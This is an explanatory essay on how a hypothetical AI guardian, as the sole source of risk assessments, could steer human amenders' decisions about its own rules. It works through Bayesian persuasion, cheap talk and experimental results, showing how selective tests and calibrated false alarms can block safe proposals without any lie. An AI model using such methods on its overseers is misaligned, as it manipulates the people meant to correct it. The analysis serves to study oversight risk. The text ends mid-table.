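# How far an AI guardian can steer changes to its own rules when it supplies the only credible risk assessment

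## The guardian, the amenders and the decision they face

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system that enforces a set of safety rules over a long period, perhaps centuries, while a human body (the amenders) keeps the formal power to change them. The rules might forbid certain weapons, or the building of any AI more capable than the guardian. The amenders could be a legislature, a treaty council or the board of the organisation that built the system. When someone proposes lifting a ban or relaxing a limit, the amenders have to judge how dangerous the change would be. The guardian may be the only party that can work this out, which would give it considerable influence over the decision even if it never says anything false. Economists have studied similar problems between people since the early 1980s, such as when sellers know more than buyers or lobbyists know more than legislators, and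 their models can be used to work out how much influence the better-informed party has.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human. People might hardly notice such a machine from day to day, since it could act as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and leave everything else alone. Bostrom allowed that the inhabitants of such a world, or their elected representatives, could decide what the singleton does, and a guardian with amenders is roughly that kind of singleton.

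In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined something more specific: a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to approach the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, and would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The abstract of a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, adds the option of a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity forever. The Nanny's built-in goals include a strong inhibition against modifying those goals and a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread them. Goertzel considered the objection that the Nanny would not let people fix a mistake they discovered in its goals. He conceded that there is no perfect solution,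 since the Nanny might also misread the instruction to be open-minded.

The physicist Max Tegmark described a system with a narrower job, the Gatekeeper, in *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the Gatekeeper as interfering as little as it can while preventing anyone from creating a second superintelligence. As a result, technological progress stops for good.

"AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how enforcement could last that long using artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, retells their argument in steps. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal. It gives that AGI authority over the machines that do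 the policing and the fighting. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it. Because AI systems change as they learn, the dominant power also reloads the original from time to time to check that its successors still hold to the same goals, which the essay compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves by treaty in the same way.

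A machine of this kind would preserve mistakes as reliably as anything else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a technology for locking in good principles could also lock in badly chosen or malicious ones, and that people usually regard the ability to modify an AI's goals as a precondition for reducing accidents. Better enforcement would not solve this problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) observes that even when a rule is enforced exactly, someone must still choose it, judge whether it is adequate and revise it as circumstances change. The need for revision is greater with Bostrom's singleton because, unlike a badly run state today, it has no neighbours to copy or lose its people to.

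So the rules need an amendment process, and someone has to be responsible for it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The same essay notes that the governing board of the project that builds a superintelligence would be the obvious body to have the final say over changes to its constitution. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on building AI systems that accept changes to their goals, warns that such a system also accepts changes that serve private interests, so its builders must take care over who may change its goals and for what purpose.

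### Why the amenders may be unable to judge

Even if the channel exists, the right people control it and the guardian will obey them, those people still have to decide whether a given change is a good idea.

One obstacle is the capability gap. Goertzel put the Nanny perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, and he meant this to be a modest design. With a gap that large, the amenders might be unable to follow an analysis of a proposal even if they could read all of it.

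Another is secrecy. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published only a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explains how it guards against misuse of its models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The full text contained, among other sensitive matter, information that could help the people the safeguards were meant to stop. A guardian's files on engineered pathogens would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since publishing the full reasons for a ban might cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

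Expertise can also disappear because nobody practises it any more. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) expects a superintelligent tier of government to displace the tiers below it gradually, through routine work, as it proves better at one kind of problem after another. People stop training for work that a machine does better, and a few generations later the amenders have no one else to ask. A ban speeds this up in its own field because it forbids the experiments that would show whether it is still needed. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* raises a similar worry that a restriction may suppress the warning or argument that would expose its defects, in which case the absence of criticism is poor evidence that the restriction is sound. The paper presents this as a possible institutional failure, not as something its theorems establish.

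None of this is inevitable, and amenders who foresaw it could pay to maintain some human expertise. Where it does happen, the amenders hold the vote but the guardian controls the facts they need to vote sensibly. The same problem affects one of the Nanny's safeguards. Goertzel gave it a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of humans would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This makes popular consent depend on what people know, in a world where the Nanny does the watching. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold worried that moral supervision by machines might be so deft that "we don't notice the fences", in which case people would not propose changes to the limits they hadn't noticed.

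Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows things the principal cannot easily observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the idea to present-day AI systems and list three sources of private information. An agent has read material its supervisor has not, the supervisor cannot tell from the agent's parameters what it will do, and the agent's reasoning reaches the supervisor selectively or not at all. The three researchers add that this private information causes no problem when the agent reports truthfully and its interests fully match the principal's. The standard remedy when interests diverge is to change the incentives. An employer who cannot see how hard a miner works can still pay a bonus when gold turns up, but it is much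 less clear what bonus one would offer a guardian.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a small existing counterpart, in which Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of its own conversations. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Human reviewers therefore set their priorities partly by a score from the system under review. Anthropic can tell how good that score is only because another classifier assessed the same conversations,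 and the amenders may have no second assessment to compare with the guardian's.

### A ban, and two starting points

Suppose the rules ban a line of research and the amenders are considering a proposal to lift the ban. The proposal is either safe or dangerous. If they adopt it, they gain 1 if it is safe and lose 9 if it is dangerous. If they reject it, nothing changes and their payoff is 0.

Let q be the probability of danger, as the amenders see it. Adopting is then worth (1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q on average, which is zero when q = 0.10. The amenders' risk threshold, t, is therefore 0.10. They adopt when q is below t and reject when q is above it.

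The amenders' prior, p, is what they believe before hearing any analysis. In one version of the case, p = 0.05, and the amenders adopt by default, for an average gain of 0.5. In the other, p = 0.30, and they reject by default and get 0.

What they believe after hearing the analysis is their posterior, and Bayes' rule says how to get from one to the other. Suppose the guardian runs a test that raises an alarm on 90% of dangerous proposals and also, wrongly, on 20% of safe ones. The amenders know both figures. They start at p = 0.30, and the test raises no alarm. Out of 1,000 proposals like this one, 300 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 30 of them. Another 700 would be safe, and the test would pass 560. So a proposal that passes belongs to a group of 590, of which 30 are dangerous:

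P(danger | no alarm) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.05

The posterior is below the threshold, so the amenders now adopt a proposal that they would otherwise have rejected. If the alarm had sounded, the same calculation would have given 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs (59% and 41% of the time), is 0.30, which is the prior. With any test, a particular result can greatly change the beliefs of people who reason by Bayes' rule, but the average change, calculated with their own probabilities, is zero.

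The amenders could protect themselves by ignoring the guardian and deciding on the prior alone, but their average gain would then be 0.5 in the first version and 0 in the second. If they knew for certain which proposals were safe, they would adopt only those, and their average gain would be 0.95 and 0.70. The guardian's knowledge could help them gain more, so they will listen to the guardian even though they have reason to suspect it.

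Here, steering means moving the amenders' decision away from the one they would make if they knew everything the guardian knows. A bad outcome alone doesn't show steering. If the guardian's only evidence is the test above, and it reports the result but the amenders still adopt a dangerous proposal, that is bad luck.

Steering also requires a guardian that cares how the vote goes. The guardian need not be malicious; it may just be more cautious than the amenders. A guardian with a risk threshold of 0.02 will want to reject every proposal whose danger is between 2% and 10%, keeping the ban where fully informed amenders would lift it. Other guardians will want the ban lifted where such amenders would keep it. Goertzel's Nanny has reasons for both positions. Its mandate to help abolish disease and scarcity is a reason to allow useful research, and its mandate to prevent technologies that threaten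 its ability to carry out its goals is a reason to keep the ban. The important cases are those where the default goes against the guardian, which happens when it wants rejection at p = 0.05 or adoption at p = 0.30.

### Lying, misleading and three standards of honesty

Lying, on the usual definition, is asserting something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. People can also mislead without lying. Suppose the guardian has run forty simulations of life without the ban, and three ended in disaster. Reporting that all forty went well would be a lie. The guardian could instead report that thirty-seven simulations went well and not mention the other three. That report would be true, but amenders who took thirty-seven for the total would wrongly conclude that no simulation ended in disaster.

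Even under a rule against lying, therefore, "the guardian is honest" could mean several things. The weakest case is an unchecked statement, which economists call cheap talk. The guardian gives up nothing by making it, and the amenders cannot verify it, so the guardian can report any number of disasters. If it tells the truth, it does so because the truth happens to suit it or because of its character, and the amenders have to guess which.

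A stricter standard requires verifiable evidence, which the guardian can withhold but cannot fake. For example, if forty simulation records each carry a seal that nobody can forge, the guardian may hand over the thirty-seven successes and withhold the other three, but it cannot invent a thirty-eighth success.

The strictest of the three is a fixed and calibrated method of reporting. Before it knows any results, the guardian binds itself to a particular analysis and a particular way of reporting the results, and then does exactly that. Economists call this commitment. Calibration means that the guardian's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 10% of the proposals to which it gives a 10% chance of danger turn out to be dangerous. Calibrated reports can still contain very little information. If 30% of all proposals are dangerous, a guardian that answers "30%" every time is perfectly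 calibrated but tells the amenders nothing about which proposals are dangerous.

The amenders can require the guardian to tell them everything it knows. But they depend on the guardian because they know less than it does, so they cannot tell whether it has complied. A requirement to follow a fixed method is easier to enforce, since the amenders can at least compare what the guardian announced with what it delivered. Under that standard they see all forty simulations, including the disasters, although the guardian still chose which forty to run.

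## The guardian chooses what to find out: Bayesian persuasion

Choosing which tests to run can give a guardian a lot of influence, even if it has to report every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much. In their model, a sender picks a method of investigation before anyone knows the result. The receiver knows the method, sees the result and decides what to do. The sender cannot alter or hide the result, and the receiver reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Even so, the sender can in many cases get the decision it wants more often than the facts would justify.

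### The prosecutor and the judge

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses a criminal trial as its example. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 for a mistake, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

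If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, but a defendant with a guilty result still has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

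The strategy works because the prosecutor loses nothing by proving the innocence of defendants the judge would have acquitted anyway. Clearing 40 of them beyond doubt makes the result for the other 60 more incriminating.

### Finding the best method

The judge's posteriors must average to her prior, as they do here: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some investigation. The sender can therefore choose the distribution first, without considering which tests or witnesses would produce it.

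The sender can find the best spread of beliefs on a graph. Let μ be the receiver's probability of guilt, and let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Suppose an investigation leads to belief μ₁ with probability τ and to belief μ₂ with probability 1 − τ. The average belief must equal the prior p, and the sender's average payoff is τv(μ₁) + (1 − τ)v(μ₂). On the graph of v, this payoff is the height at p of the straight line joining the points at μ₁ and μ₂, so the sender chooses the beliefs that make this line highest at p.

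Drawing the highest such line for every prior gives a new curve, V, which economists call the concave closure or concave envelope of v. It is the lowest curve that never dips below v and never bends upwards, like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. In symbols, V(μ) = sup{z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v)}, where co(v) is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph of v. The sender's best payoff is V(p), so the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(p) is greater than v(p). For the prosecutor, V(μ) = 2μ for μ from 0 to 0.5, so V(0.3) = 0.6.

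### Blocking a proposal that the amenders would adopt

In the running example, the amenders' risk threshold is t = 0.10. Suppose p = 0.05, so the amenders adopt by default, but the guardian wants them to reject. The guardian is in the prosecutor's position, with "dangerous" in place of "guilty".

The guardian should warn in every dangerous case, since leaving one out would only weaken its warnings. It should also warn in as many safe cases as it can without making its warnings too weak to act on. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. If the guardian warns about all 50 dangerous proposals and 450 of the safe ones (about 47.4%), it issues 500 warnings, of which 10% concern a dangerous proposal. At 10% the amenders are indifferent, and the model assumes that they then do what the guardian prefers. If they didn't, the guardian could drop one false alarm to raise the share just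 above 10%. Either way, about half of all proposals fail, although only 5% are dangerous.

The guardian's payoff steps from 0 to 1 at μ = t, so the envelope is V(μ) = μ/t for any belief below the threshold, and in general the largest share of proposals the guardian can block is p/t. This limit also follows without the envelope, because the amenders reject only when their posterior is at least t, and their posteriors average to p. If they rejected more than p/t of the proposals, the rejected ones alone would pull the average above p.

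This argument holds however the guardian communicates, as long as the amenders correctly interpret what they hear. So p/t is also an upper limit on what the guardian could achieve with cheap talk or selective evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove for their general model that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain.

A guardian could apply the method by using a stress test with assumptions about human error so pessimistic that every dangerous proposal and nearly half of the safe ones fail. It would then announce that a proposal had failed and that one in ten failing proposals is dangerous. Both statements would be true, and the probabilities would be perfectly calibrated.

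Alternatively, the guardian might know exactly which proposals are dangerous but report this coarsely under a fixed rule, as a school does when it gives only a few broad grades. The mathematics is the same, but the two cases differ under the strict definition of steering. A guardian that runs only the blunt test knows no more than the amenders do, so it has not moved them away from the decision they would make with its knowledge. That looks like a loophole, so for judging influence it makes more sense to ask what the guardian could have found out. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this by letting the "state of the world" stand for the result of the most informative test available to the sender.

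### When the default changes

At p = 0.30 the amenders reject by default, so a guardian that wants rejection need only give an uninformative assessment. Every proposal then fails, although 70% are safe.

A guardian that wants adoption has a harder task, because it must lower the amenders' probability of danger to 10%. Of 1,000 proposals, 700 are safe, and it reassures the amenders about all of them. It can also reassure them about roughly 78 dangerous proposals before more than 10% of the group is dangerous. The amenders therefore adopt about 778 of the 1,000 proposals, a share of 0.78. In general, the largest share the guardian can get adopted is (1 − p)/(1 − t), by the same averaging argument applied to the probability of safety.

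The two limits move in opposite directions as the amenders become more cautious. The table gives both limits for several thresholds. It also shows how large the loss from adopting a dangerous proposal must be to produce each threshold, if the gain from adopting a safe one is 1.

| Risk threshold t | Loss if dangerous | Most the guardian can block, p = 0.05 | Most it can get adopted, p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
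| 0.50 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 50% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 100% | 73.7% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100% | 70.7% |

Fully informed amenders would reject 5% of the proposals at p = 0.05 and adopt 70% of them at p = 0.30, whatever their threshold. Cautious amenders are hard to persuade to adopt dangerous proposals but very easy to frighten into rejecting safe ones. At t = 0.01, a guardian that wants adoption can get fewer than one dangerous proposal adopted for every hundred proposals considered. The rules an AI guardian enforces would presumably concern disasters much worse than a loss of 9, so the amenders' threshold would be low, and a guardian that wants to keep the rules as they are would have most of the room for steering.

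When the guardian wants rejection, amenders whose attitude to risk is closer to its own get worse information from it. At t = 0.50, the guardian can add only 50 false alarms to its 50 true ones, so a warning means a 50% chance of danger. At t = 0.10, it can add 450, so a warning means only a 10% chance. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing preferences closer together can make the sender's best method either more or less informative. It can become less informative because a receiver who already leans the sender's way needs less evidence.

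### Who gets the value of the information

At p = 0.05, the amenders gain an average of 0.50 per proposal without advice and would gain 0.95 with full information. When the guardian uses its best method, they adopt only the 500 proposals in every 1,000 that carry no warning. These are all safe, so the average gain is again 0.50 per proposal. The guardian's analysis therefore doesn't increase their average gain, even though it is accurate and they use it correctly.

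Advice helps a decision-maker only if it leads to a better decision than they would have made without it. When there is no warning, the amenders adopt, as they would have done anyway. When there is one, they reject, but this leaves them no better off, because the guardian has set the strength of the warning so that adopting and rejecting are equally good. Adopting 500 proposals with a warning would gain 450 from the safe ones and lose 450 on the 50 dangerous ones. If the warning were any stronger, the amenders would benefit from hearing it, and the guardian could have raised a few more false alarms and still had the proposals rejected. With 440 false alarms instead of 450, for example, the amenders would gain 0.51.

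The same thing happens at p = 0.30 with a guardian that wants adoption. The amenders gain 700 from the safe proposals and lose 700 on the roughly 78 dangerous ones that get through, which leaves them with 0, the same as if they had kept the ban. Full information would have given them 0.70 per proposal. The payoff is like that in the first case, but people living with the results might see the two cases differently, since one guardian only withholds benefits and the other lets through about a quarter of the dangerous proposals.

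Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a seller who does this to customers. A well-designed free trial leaves some people sure that the product is not for them and the rest just positive enough to buy. The seller takes the entire consumer surplus, which is the benefit buyers would otherwise have enjoyed beyond the price.

Bayesian amenders never end up worse off than they would be without advice, because they could always ignore it. The harm is that they miss the benefit of fuller information, and this depends on the guardian being their only source. After a guilty result, for instance, the judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more evidence would benefit her.

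### Many questions at once

Real amenders would face more than one question, and a guardian might not be able to keep them undecided about all of them. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied an AI system that advises a person on n yes-or-no questions. The person scores a point for each correct answer, and the AI scores a point for each "yes", right or wrong. A wrong "yes" is as bad for the person as a wrong "no", so the threshold for answering "yes" to each question is a probability of 1/2.

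Let R₀ be the person's expected score without advice, and R_max the highest expected score that the person can have when the AI uses a method that is best for itself. Yachbes and Tardos proved that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

A perfect score is n, so the advice can close at most half of the gap between answering from the prior and knowing everything. Someone who answers from the prior gets at least half of the questions right on average, so R_max is at most 3/2 of R₀. The person may well gain nothing from the advice.

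The first of the proof's two parts establishes a trade-off between the person's score and the AI's. On each question, both can score if the true answer is yes, but exactly one of them scores if it is no. Over all n questions, the person's expected score R and the AI's expected score S therefore satisfy R + S ≤ n + P, where P is the expected number of questions whose true answer is yes. A high score for the AI thus forces a low one for the person.

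The other part shows that the AI can always do fairly well. Suppose it looks at the true list of answers, draws a second list at random from the prior, and shows the person both without revealing which is real. Each list is equally likely to be the true one. If either list has a yes for a question, the probability of yes is at least 1/2, so the person answers yes. When the true answer is yes with probability k, this happens with probability 2k − k². The AI can get at most min(1, 2k) from that question, and 2k − k² is at least halfway between k and this maximum. If M is the sum of the maximums, then S ≥ (M + P)/2. The AI's best method does at least this well, so R ≤ n − (M − P)/2. The person's score without advice is R₀ = n − (M − P), and substituting this gives the bound.

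When the questions are independent, the person gains nothing. The AI can treat each question separately, just as the guardian treated a single proposal, and keep the probability of every doubtful yes at exactly 1/2. If the questions are slightly dependent, so that every combination of answers is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, the person gains at most ηn points across n questions. With twenty questions and η = 0.05, that is at most one more right answer.

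When the questions are more strongly connected, the AI cannot hold every belief at the threshold, because a message about one question also changes what the person thinks about the others. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a case with six questions in which the person scores 3.1 without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI's maximums for the questions taken separately add up to 5.8, but the connections limit its total to 5, and the person gains the other 0.8. The best possible constant is not yet known, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

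These figures depend on the threshold of 1/2 and do not apply to amenders who reject at 10%. The result for independent questions still applies to them, because a guardian can use its best method on each unrelated proposal in turn. Amenders have a better chance of learning something when several proposals depend on the same facts, such as whether laboratories can contain a certain pathogen.

### When persuasion does not work

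A sender gains nothing if the receiver already does what the sender wants, or if the sender has no news it would want to share. Otherwise, a yes-or-no vote suits the sender well. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender with news it would want to share can always gain when the receiver has a finite number of options and clearly prefers one of them under its prior beliefs. The sender arranges a small chance of evidence strong enough to change the decision. The rest of the time, the receiver's beliefs shift slightly the other way, but not enough to affect the decision.

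Decisions on a continuous scale can be different. Suppose the amenders set a numerical limit in proportion to the estimated probability of danger, and the guardian's payoff rises in proportion to the limit's strictness. The average estimate stays at p whatever the guardian reveals, so the average limit stays the same too. Here v is a straight line and V equals v, so the guardian gains nothing by choosing what to reveal. If v curves downwards, the guardian loses by revealing anything.

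Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy level that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants a weighted mix of that level and a fixed, more extreme one. The lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything if the socially best level has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. A slanted study is never the best choice, which is odd given how often industry-funded research seems to favour the industry. To explain this, they suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

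Persuasion can also fail because people react too weakly. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) modelled a receiver who moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, as someone who distrusts advice from machines might. To move such a receiver from the prior p to the threshold t, the true probability of danger given a warning must be p + (t − p)/α. If α is 0.5, that probability must be 15% instead of 10% in the running example, so the guardian can block only a third of proposals. If α is below (t − p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.05 here, even proof of danger would not bring the amenders to the threshold.

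The same formula gives a much higher threshold for reassurance. At p = 0.30, amenders will keep the ban even after a proof of safety unless α is at least 0.67. General distrust of the guardian therefore blocks good news much more than bad news, which helps a guardian that wants to keep the ban.

The guardian would not need to know α in advance. It could begin with warnings that were stronger than necessary and weaken them in small steps until the amenders ignored one. It should approach the limit from the strong side, because a warning that is slightly too weak loses the vote, while one that is slightly too strong only gives up a few false alarms that the amenders would have believed. Pan and colleagues showed that over T decisions, the total loss from learning α in this way grows only as fast as log log T, which hardly grows at all. They also showed that a receiver with this bias is no worse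 off with persuasion than without it.

### When the guardian and the amenders start from different beliefs

So far, both sides have had the same prior, but their priors might differ, especially about events that have never happened. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, studied two people who openly disagree about how likely something is but agree on how often a test would give each result for each possible truth.

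Under those conditions, each side's posterior determines the other's, whatever the test. With two possibilities, if the amenders' prior odds of danger are some fraction of the guardian's, their posterior odds will be the same fraction of the guardian's after any result. So disagreement only changes how often the guardian expects each result. It doesn't give the guardian any new ways to move the amenders' beliefs.

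Suppose the amenders' prior is 0.05 and the guardian's is 0.20. The guardian's best method is still to warn in every dangerous case and in 47.4% of safe ones. The amenders expect it to warn half the time, but the guardian expects to warn 58% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.474). After a warning, the amenders' probability of danger is 10% and the guardian's is about 35%. By its own estimate, the guardian benefits more from this method than it would if the two sides agreed.

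When there are more than two possibilities, disagreement about their probabilities can give a sender a reason to persuade that it would not otherwise have. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. She would not want a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit, because she thinks it would disappoint him. But she can order one that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. Learning that it is 1.5 would lower his effort to 1.5. Ruling out 1.5 would raise his effort to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is far more likely than 1. She thinks the study has a 0.90 probability of ruling out 1.5, so she expects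 his effort to average 1.8. If they had shared a prior, no study could have raised the average effort she expected.

Alonso and Câmara proved that this is typical. If the receiver's action equals the expected value of some quantity with three or more possible values, and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action, then the sender gains for almost every pair of priors, even if its only aim is to make the receiver do badly. With just two possible values, there are exceptions. In one, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wants, and the sender wants an action at or below the low value when the true value is high, and at or above the high value when the true value is low. The sender then cannot gain, whatever the priors.

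### Do people respond as the model predicts?

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory on 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. Receivers earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and senders earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In the version closest to the trial example, senders had to choose in advance how often to send each message for each colour, and receivers saw this choice. The prior probability of red was 1/3 and the threshold for guessing red was 1/2, so a sender with the best strategy could get receivers to guess red two-thirds of the time, by always sending "red" for a red ball and sending it half the time for a blue one.

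Senders revealed fairly close to the amount of information the theory predicts. One measure is how much higher a Bayesian receiver's probability of red would be, on average, when the ball is red than when it is blue. The theory predicts a gap of 0.25, and the students produced 0.30. But they used the information less skilfully than the theory assumes, and many of their messages would not have persuaded a Bayesian. Even with real receivers, senders earned more by revealing part of the truth than by revealing all of it, and they earned the least by revealing nothing.

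In another version, senders could not name the wrong colour but could send an empty message. With full commitment, this restriction should make no difference, but senders revealed much more than predicted. If Bayesian receivers had acted on the messages, the correlation between the guess and the ball would have been 0.77, against a predicted 0.50. Fréchette and colleagues attribute the difference largely to senders who behaved as if they could not commit, and so failed to exploit their advantage. An AI system much more capable than the amenders would presumably not make that mistake.

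The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) examines how receivers behaved in a treatment with only two messages. When the message was "red" and the evidence put the probability of red at 1/2 or more, the students guessed red 62% of the time, whereas a Bayesian would always have done so. When the evidence fell short, they still guessed red 21% of the time. In more than four-fifths of their guesses, 89% of the students followed a personal cut-off, but these cut-offs varied widely. About a quarter of the students were within five percentage points of the Bayesian benchmark, while others were sceptical or gullible.

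Sceptical amenders would ignore a warning that implied exactly a 10% chance of danger, so the guardian would have to use stronger warnings and leave them part of the benefit. Gullible amenders would reject amendments on weaker evidence, and the limit of p/t would not protect them, because it assumes that they interpret warnings correctly.

In the supplement, Fréchette and colleagues also tested whether senders reveal more to receivers who are harder to persuade. They ran a further treatment with 72 students, changing the payments so that a receiver needed a 75% probability of red before guessing it. The gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42, less than the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

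Other laboratory studies found similar results. The 2019 working paper by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego describes an experiment by Nguyen in which a large share of senders chose the best available method given how receivers behaved. In another experiment, by Aristidou and co-workers, senders did better by designing information than by offering money. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the evidence from outside the laboratory quite sparse.

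Language models can already use a form of this strategy in conversation. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a model tell its listener how often it would be honest if the news were bad, describe the case, and then lead the listener through the calculation. The listeners in the main tests were also language models. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader and the relevant probabilities supplied, they accepted 98% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary persuasion. When the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, the technique succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary persuasion, although a version in everyday language reached 96%. Nothing forced the persuader to be honest as often as it had said it would be, so a listener could calculate correctly from a number the persuader had invented.

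## When the amenders cannot inspect the guardian's method

A guardian that blocks half of all proposals when only 5% are dangerous relies on the amenders knowing how it investigates and what it reports after each result. But they may not be able to know this. A guardian could announce a stress test with a fixed rate of false alarms, then fail whichever proposals it wanted to block. Amenders who cannot follow the analysis cannot rule this out.

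Suppose the guardian always wants rejection, the amenders know this, and nobody can check what it tells them. If saying "this proposal is dangerous" led the amenders to reject, the guardian would say it about every proposal. The warning would then carry no information, so the amenders' probability of danger would stay at 5% and they would adopt the proposal. No other wording would work any better. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) gives this argument for a seller whose customers will not buy without good news. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) lists a sender who always wants the same action among the standard cases in which cheap talk conveys nothing.

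A binding method therefore raises the share of proposals the guardian can block from zero to 50%, while leaving the amenders' average gain unchanged. The guardian may offer to publish its method and stick to it just to gain this influence, so such an offer is not evidence of good intentions.

### How far to loosen a rule

Claims that the amenders cannot check can have more effect when the question is one of degree. Suppose the amenders are setting a limit on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a total ban). The best setting for them is ω, which only the guardian knows, and they initially consider every value equally likely. The guardian wants the limit stricter than ω by a fixed amount b, its bias. If the amenders choose a, their payoff is −(a − ω)² and the guardian's is −(a − ω − b)². Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can communicate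 in problems of this type.

The guardian cannot credibly report an exact number. If the amenders believed its number, it would add b to the truth. If they subtracted b to compensate, it would add 2b, and so on. But it can credibly report a range. If the only messages are "fairly loose" and "strict", and they lead to very different limits, a guardian that wants a limit slightly stricter than "fairly loose" may find "strict" too strict, which gives it less reason to exaggerate.

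In equilibrium, the guardian divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains ω, and the amenders choose the midpoint. Consider a boundary t between an interval of length ℓⱼ and the next one up, of length ℓⱼ₊₁. The two messages lead to limits of t − ℓⱼ/2 and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2. When ω is exactly at the boundary, the guardian must be indifferent between them, so its ideal limit, t + b, must lie halfway between:

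t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4 = t + b, and therefore ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. For N intervals to fill the scale exactly, the first must have length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. This has to be positive, which limits the number of intervals to

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 0.12, for instance, there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the amenders set the limit at 0.13 or 0.63.

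| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Amenders' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
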